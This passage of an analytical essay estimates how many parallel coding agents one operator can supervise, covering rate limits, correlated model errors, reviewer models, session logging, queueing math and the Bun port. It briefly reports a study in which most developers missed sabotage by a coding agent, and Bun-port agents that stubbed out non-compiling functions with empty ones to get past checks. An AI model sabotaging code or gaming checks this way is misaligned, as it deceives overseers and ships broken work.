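Agents working in separate copies still share an internet connection and an account with the company that runs the model. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident during the researchers' own work, when they started 11 Claude Code agents at once through one account and one network proxy. Three agents failed, two from reset connections and one from a server error. Each of the three had already processed about 45,000 tokens (word fragments), and the failures wasted about 15 minutes. Agyemang and colleagues believe that all 11 would have survived if they had been started five seconds apart, but they did not repeat the incident under controlled conditions.

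The later experiments used a simulated server. Five simulated agents all finished, but when ten shared a limit of 50 requests a minute, all ten failed. A scheduler between the agents and the server reduced the failures to one in ten. The simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, so agents with better error handling would fail less often.

Agents that hit a limit together and retry separately may all try again at the same moment and exceed it again. The scheduler instead retries on behalf of all the agents and spaces out the requests. In a simulation of the 11-agent incident, seven agents died without this feature and none died with the full scheduler, although two died in another run of the same scenario.

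A shared request limit can cap the number of agents before the operator's attention does. In an invented example, the limit is 50 requests a minute and each agent makes 12, so four agents fit and a fifth slows them all down. The fan-out formula still gives 5 because it includes only the operator's time.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Agents that never touch each other's work can still fail together if they run on similar models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from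 different companies and had different architectures.

Kim and colleagues also discuss a parallel paper, *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), which found with a different measure that more capable models make more similar mistakes. That measure adjusts for accuracy, so two models don't score as similar just because both are usually right.

Studies of newer models also generally find that different models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

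Other studies report an error correlation, which is 0 if two models fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. All three were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

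$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

Errors are more strongly correlated between repeated runs of one model than between different models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.80 between runs of one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports 0.91 and 0.59 for small models that estimate quantities. It also found almost no correlation in the error that remained after subtracting what a model's runs share on each question. Running one model many times therefore averages out its random errors but not the errors its runs share.

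In all these studies, the models answered the same questions. The results therefore apply to an operator who gives five agents the same task and picks the most common answer, or who has one agent review another. They don't show how often five agents on five different tasks fail together. Shared failures among those agents are more likely to come from an outage, a wrong requirement, or a shared instructions file with an error, such as an outdated library name. None of these studies measured how much correlation such causes produce.

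### Five agents with a common cause

If each of five agents fails on 20% of its runs and the failures are independent, all five fail in 0.2⁵ of batches, or 0.03%. A beta-binomial model adds correlation by letting the failure rate vary from batch to batch. Some batches have an easy codebase and correct instructions, while others have a fault that affects every agent. Within a batch, the agents fail independently at that batch's rate.

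The model draws the rate from a beta distribution, whose two parameters *a* and *b* set the average failure rate, *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation, 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). An average of 20% and an invented correlation of 0.5 require *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8. The chance that all five agents fail is then

$$\frac{0.2}{1}\times\frac{1.2}{2}\times\frac{2.2}{3}\times\frac{3.2}{4}\times\frac{4.2}{5} \approx 0.059$$

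Each factor is the chance that the next agent fails, given that all the earlier ones have. The first agent fails 20% of the time, but after four failures the fifth agent has an 84% chance of failing. All five fail in about 6% of batches, nearly 200 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The 6% depends on the statistical model as well as the correlation. Chen proves that the correlation between pairs does not determine how often a whole group fails. In one test on mathematics problems, all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model based on their correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so it is imprecise. Chen explains such results with a common-shock model, in which a shared cause sometimes makes every agent fail and the agents otherwise fail independently. To produce a 20% failure rate and a correlation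 of 0.5, the shared cause has to occur in one batch in nine, and each agent has to fail 10% of the time in the other batches.

| Agents that fail | Independent | Beta-binomial | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 61% | 52% |
| One or two | 61% | 21% | 36% |
| Three or four | 6% | 12% | 1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 6% | 11% |

Every column averages one failure per batch. If each failure takes the same time to correct, the operator's average workload and the fan-out are also the same across columns. Correlated failures produce more batches with no failures and more in which everything fails.

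When several agents in a batch fail together, their stops lengthen the operator's queue. Suppose each failure adds 10 minutes to the usual 5-minute stop. If all five agents fail and stop at once, and the operator handles them one at a time, the work takes 75 minutes and an agent waits 30 minutes on average. An operator who plans for one failure per batch will not have set aside enough time.

Correlation also makes a good batch weaker evidence that the agents are reliable. Under Hossain and colleagues' formula, five agents with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Thirty audits spread over six such batches therefore provide about as much information as ten independent audits. The operator learns more by auditing one agent in each of 30 batches.

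### Reviewers that share the mistake

An operator who uses one model to check another's work depends on the reviewer being right when the author is wrong. If both are wrong 20% of the time, independence implies that the reviewer misses 20% of the author's errors. With correlation, the chance that both are wrong is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) = 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$$

The author is wrong in 20% of cases, and the reviewer misses the error in 12% of all cases, so it misses 0.12/0.20, or 60%, of the author's errors. It catches two errors in five, rather than the four in five it seemed to catch.

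Suppose the operator relies entirely on the reviewing model's verdict and, as in the earlier example, a caught error takes 10 minutes of the operator's time and a missed error takes 60. Ignoring false alarms, the independent reviewer gives an effective interaction time of 9 minutes and a fan-out of 3.2, while the correlated reviewer gives an interaction time of 13 minutes and a fan-out of 2.5.

Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used models to grade other models. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted any wrong answer they would have given themselves. They also underrated more accurate models because they marked some correct answers as wrong. An operator whose reviewing model is weaker than the model it reviews therefore also has to deal with false alarms.

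The evidence partly supports choosing a reviewer from another company. In Chen's data, two different models share fewer errors than two runs of one model. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). The leading models' correlation with smaller open-weight models was only 0.07, but the smaller models were right much less often, which limits the value of their independence. Adding five of them to six leading models doubled the effective number of judges, but a majority vote of all 11 scored 91.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone scored 93.3%.

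Independent tests avoid this problem unless a similar model wrote them. But if the requirement is wrong, the faulty work may pass both the tests and the review.

### One correction for all of them

Failures with a common cause can take less time to fix because one correction may serve every agent. Suppose that finding and correcting the cause takes 10 minutes, and restarting each of the five agents takes 2. The operator then spends 20 minutes, instead of 50, on five failures. In the common-shock model, the average time spent on failures falls from 10 minutes per batch to 6.7, and fan-out rises from 3.9 to 4.2. An operator may therefore prefer failures with a common cause if the overall failure rate is the same.

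For example, when one simulated agent session failed because of an error message that Agyemang and colleagues' scheduler didn't recognise, they added the message to the scheduler's list, and it could then retry after that error for every agent. An outage also takes little of the operator's time, since the agents stop visibly and the operator can restart them when the service returns.

The saving depends on how soon the operator notices the common cause. Suppose an outdated line in an instructions file produces faulty work that passes review for three hours. Five agents in perfect rotation finish 36 runs in that time. Correcting the line prevents the same fault in later runs, but the 36 earlier ones still need repair. If the operator spends 2 minutes per run telling the agents to redo it, the repair takes 72 minutes. If each run takes 10 minutes to repair, the total is six hours, and more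 if later work depends on the faulty code.

Some common causes also can't be fixed with a single correction. An operator can edit an instructions file but not a model, and a rule that prevents one known mistake doesn't reveal the others. The argument that shared failures take little effort to correct is therefore strong for outages and for faulty instructions that cause visible failures, but weak for errors that the agents and their reviewers share.

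An operator can reduce the rework caused by faults common to all agents by testing new instructions on one agent before starting the rest. In the invented example, this delays the other four agents by 25 minutes, the length of one run and one stop. If the instructions contain such a fault and the review catches it, the operator has one result to redo instead of five.

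## From session logs to a number of agents

A team can measure most of the quantities discussed so far in its own work. It should start with one class of tasks, such as bug fixes in a single repository that already has tests, because an average over bug fixes and redesigns describes neither well. It also has to choose an acceptable error rate, the share of accepted work that it will allow to be wrong. An operator can always run another agent by checking less, so the number of agents means little unless the error rate stays fixed.

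### What to record

For each run, the team logs when the agent starts, when it stops, when the operator notices, when the operator replies, and when the agent resumes.

| Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Start to stop | Length of the run |
| Stop to notice | Time before the operator is aware of the stop |
| Notice to reply | Interaction time, including switching |
| Reply to resume | Delay in the agent's software |

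If the operator notices that an agent has stopped but finishes with another agent first, the third interval also includes the time the stopped agent spends waiting its turn. The team can subtract this wait because the log shows when the operator replied to the other agent.

Existing logs cover agents' activity well. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of cloud agents on GitHub, including failed ones, nearly all from GitHub's own Copilot agent. The logs contain prompts, reasoning and commands, with links to the resulting pull requests. Tasks averaged about 1.7 sessions each, so follow-up requests are common. But a log of an agent's actions doesn't include how long the developer spent reading the result, so a team needs another source for that, such as a record of which session window is in front.

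The log should also mark whether a reply gives the agent new work or corrects the last run. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they corrected the agent once it had finished. Counting only interruptions would miss most corrections.

### Runs that the operator cuts short

If an operator interrupts an agent that was doing well, the log shows only that the agent could have run for at least that long. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Suppose ten runs last 160 minutes in total, and the operator ended two of them because the requirements had changed. The plain average is 16 minutes. If the agent is equally likely to stop in any minute, dividing the 160 minutes by the eight runs that ended on their own gives a better estimate of 20 minutes.

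The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical research, doesn't need that assumption:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

*S*(*t*) is the estimated share of runs that would last longer than *t*. At each time *t*ᵢ when runs ended on their own, *d*ᵢ is the number that did so and *n*ᵢ is the number still going just before. An interrupted run counts toward *n*ᵢ until the interruption.

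The method assumes that interruptions are unrelated to how well a run was going, which is often false. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction. A run that the operator stopped because it was going wrong should therefore count as having ended, ideally at the moment the work went wrong. Treating it as censored would overestimate the neglect time.

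### Auditing what the operator accepted

Someone other than the operator should audit a random sample of accepted tasks, because the operator's approval is weak evidence that the work is correct. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor had warned them. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to find than deliberate sabotage.

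If the audits find more errors than the team allows, the operator has to review more carefully, and the team has to measure interaction time again. The audits also provide the time that later repairs take, which is missing from session logs.

### The invented example with every cost included

In the invented example, switching adds 3 minutes to the 5-minute stop after each 20-minute run, and unreported errors add another 5 on average. Each stop then takes the operator 13 minutes, and the maximum falls from 5 agents to 20/13 + 1, or about 2.5.

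The machine-repair model then allows for irregular stops:

| Agents | Utilization | Finished runs per hour | Agents working on average | Average wait in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.8 | 0.6 | none |
| 2 | 68% | 3.1 | 1.0 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 86% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 95% | 4.4 | 1.5 | 22 minutes |
| 5 | 98% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 33 minutes |

Two agents already bring the operator close to the 70% utilization limit from the drone studies. Adding a third would increase the work completed by about a quarter, but the operator would be busy 86% of the time and the average wait would more than double. With the 5-minute stop alone, four agents kept the operator about as busy as two do now.

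The table assumes exponential times, but a team with a log can avoid that assumption by drawing run lengths and stop lengths at random from its own records and simulating the queue. In the invented example, 80% of stops take 8 minutes, 14% take 18 because review catches an error, and 6% take 68 because of a late repair. The average is still 13 minutes, and with two agents utilization barely changes. But an agent that stops at the beginning of a 68-minute repair waits more than an hour, which a team couldn't tell from the average.

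### Halving and doubling the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time. The starting values are a ceiling of 2.5 and two agents within the 70% limit.

| Input | Ceiling if halved | Ceiling if doubled | Agents within the limit if halved | Agents within the limit if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run length (20 minutes) | 1.8 | 4.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Attention (5 minutes) | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 |
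| Switching (3 minutes) | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unreported errors (5 minutes) | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 |

Halving any one of the three parts of the time spent at each stop does not let an operator run a third agent, and if any one of them doubles, the operator can run only one agent. Halving all three has the same effect as doubling the run length. Running three agents therefore requires either much longer runs that take no longer to review, or reductions in all three parts.

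The drop to one agent depends on the exact limit. With switching at 6 minutes, two agents take up 74% of the operator's time, which some people could probably sustain. The estimated time lost to errors can also be wrong by far more than a factor of two, because some late repairs may take a whole day.

Published run lengths give even less certain results, because nobody has published the matching interaction times. Anthropic's median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Assuming a stop after such a turn takes a minute, the ceiling is 0.75/1 + 1, or about 1.8 agents. Assuming 15 seconds gives 4, and assuming 5 minutes gives less than 1.2. The assumed time must be for stops after short turns, so the 13 minutes from the invented example does not apply. These ceilings also use the median run length, not the mean.

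### Adding agents until accepted work stops rising

The calculated number of agents is a starting point for a trial. The operator works with one, two and three agents for a week each, preferably in random order so that growing experience doesn't favour the larger numbers. The team counts the tasks it accepts each week and later subtracts those that turn out to be wrong. These counts reflect the operator's fatigue and conflicts between agents, which the formula leaves out.

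The trial can quickly show whether a second agent helps, but it takes longer to show whether a fourth does. Suppose the invented operator supervises agents for 20 hours a week. The model predicts about 36 finished runs with one agent, 63 with two, 79 with three and 88 with four. If weekly counts vary like random arrivals, the counts for three and four agents will each typically differ from their predicted values by about 9, which is as large as the predicted gain from the fourth agent. The team would need about ten weeks at each setting to detect that gain reliably. If the team can't see any gain after a few weeks, it has little reason to keep the fourth agent, which also makes the operator busier.

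### How many agents developers report

Developers who describe their own practice mostly report running fewer than ten agents at once. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, once had six terminals open with the same instructions for six different software packages, and called this probably his most extreme case. He quotes another developer, Peter Steinberger, who runs three to eight agents, most of them in the same folder. Osmani, in *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), says his own limit is three or four. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, in *New trend*, that he runs parallel agents less than he used to because he can review only so much.

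For a two-hour session with three agents, Osmani chooses tasks whose results he can review in 30 minutes each. If the reviews fall within the two hours, they take up 75% of his time. He finds that three well-reviewed agents yield more usable work than six half-supervised ones, and advises people to stop adding agents when they lose confidence in what they are accepting. This is an informal version of the trial above, with the operator's confidence in place of an audit, so it will fail for operators who feel confident about work that is wrong.

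These accounts agree with the interviews in *ParallelPilot*, where three sessions were the most common setup. They can't confirm the ceiling of 2.5, because that figure was calculated from invented inputs. They also give the number of open sessions, not the number of agents doing useful work. In the invented example, an operator with four agents could truthfully report running four even though, on average, only 1.5 are working.

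The number of agents a person can manage also depends on the kind of task. Willison's six agents were applying one upgrade, so he could switch between them without learning a new problem each time.

### The Bun port

The largest well-documented case of one person supervising agents exceeds these numbers by an order of magnitude. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. In a July post, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator reports that one engineer and up to 64 simultaneous agents translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust and got every test to pass in 11 days (Sumner, 2026). He estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year.

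Sumner managed his 64 agents through workflows, which are programs that hand out tasks to agents in a loop, instead of answering each agent himself. He used about 50 workflows and ran at most four at once, with 16 agents in each. Typically, one agent made a change, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. Sumner read their output and, when something went wrong, usually had Claude change the loop instead of repairing the code by hand. If each workflow counts as one thing to supervise, he was supervising about as many as Osmani does.

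Several conditions made this possible:

- Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that the port did not affect. The agents could find most of their own mistakes without asking anyone.

- The old program defined the correct behaviour, so few design questions remained. Sumner settled many of them beforehand in three hours of discussion with Claude, which produced a guide for all the agents, and then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.

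- Many of the agents' failures had a common cause that he could remove once. Two minutes into the full run, agents began to disrupt each other's work with Git commands, and he had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid them. Later, agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty ones, and a new rule for the reviewing agents stopped this.

Gergely Orosz writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a project like this needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and a large budget. The port used about $165,000 worth of model time at list prices.

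Even this test suite missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust's release builds skipped a step that the debug builds performed, which broke a feature of Bun's development server.

The post doesn't contain the data for a fan-out estimate. Sumner says he monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, but doesn't say how many hours he worked, how often he intervened, or how long each intervention took. The closest thing to a neglect time is Orosz's report that agents fixed compiler errors on their own from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the team slept. The agents' activity also varied, with 695 commits in the busiest hour and one in some others. The 11 days exclude later security reviews and regression fixes, and the estimate of three engineers for a year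 is Sumner's own. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model.

Willison describes another large project, in which the coding-tool company Cursor ran hundreds of agents for close to a week to write a web browser. When Cursor announced the project, its automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, Willison built the browser from Cursor's code, and it worked but had visible display errors. The example shows that a company can keep hundreds of agents busy, but it is harder to tell how much of the million lines of code they wrote is useful.

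### Busy agents and finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this gap for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one in the same calendar week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread, and compared how their activity changed. The figures below combine the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

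| Measure | Activity after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work of reviewing and releasing it. With a single stage and equal weights (invented for illustration), their type of production function is

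$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *A* is the code that reaches the stage, *H* is human effort, and −3 follows from the elasticity. If both start at 1 and the code increases to 2.8, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code, it rises only to 1.26. An operator who adds agents without gaining any time to review their work is in a similar position.

The study did not examine people who run several agents at once, and it was not an experiment, although the adopters' activity had followed the same trend as their matches' before adoption. Releases are also an imperfect measure of useful output, because developers may put more into each one and the public GitHub data leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. But app stores provide some independent support. The number of new apps increased in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer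 and colleagues examined, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any. The data can't rule out that people need time to discover new apps.

### Will the number stay small?

Some developers expect better tools to raise the number of agents per person enormously, and they can point to the Bun port, the browser project and the growth in task horizons. This evidence shows what agents can do when a program can check the result. Most of it comes from individual projects reported by companies that sell AI tools, and it rarely includes the supervisor's time.

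Others think human judgment limits an operator to a few agents. Osmani argues that an operator cannot evaluate and decide in parallel, however many agents are running. The evidence for this view is mostly developers' accounts of their own experience, along with the attenuation that Demirer and colleagues found. Reading speed also supports it. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5, so nobody could keep up with everything that even one agent writes. But this evidence reflects tools and habits up to 2026, and Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to depend partly on whether future models write code that needs less review.

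The two views partly concern different quantities. Sumner supervised 64 agents but no more than four workflows, because tests and other agents handled most of the stops that would otherwise have reached him. If tests and reviewing agents settled nine out of ten stops in the invented example, each agent would work for 200 minutes between visits from the operator. If a visit still took 13 minutes, the ceiling would be 200/13 + 1, or about 16 agents. But the remaining stops would probably be the hardest, and if each took an hour, the ceiling would be 200/60 + 1, or about 4.3 agents.
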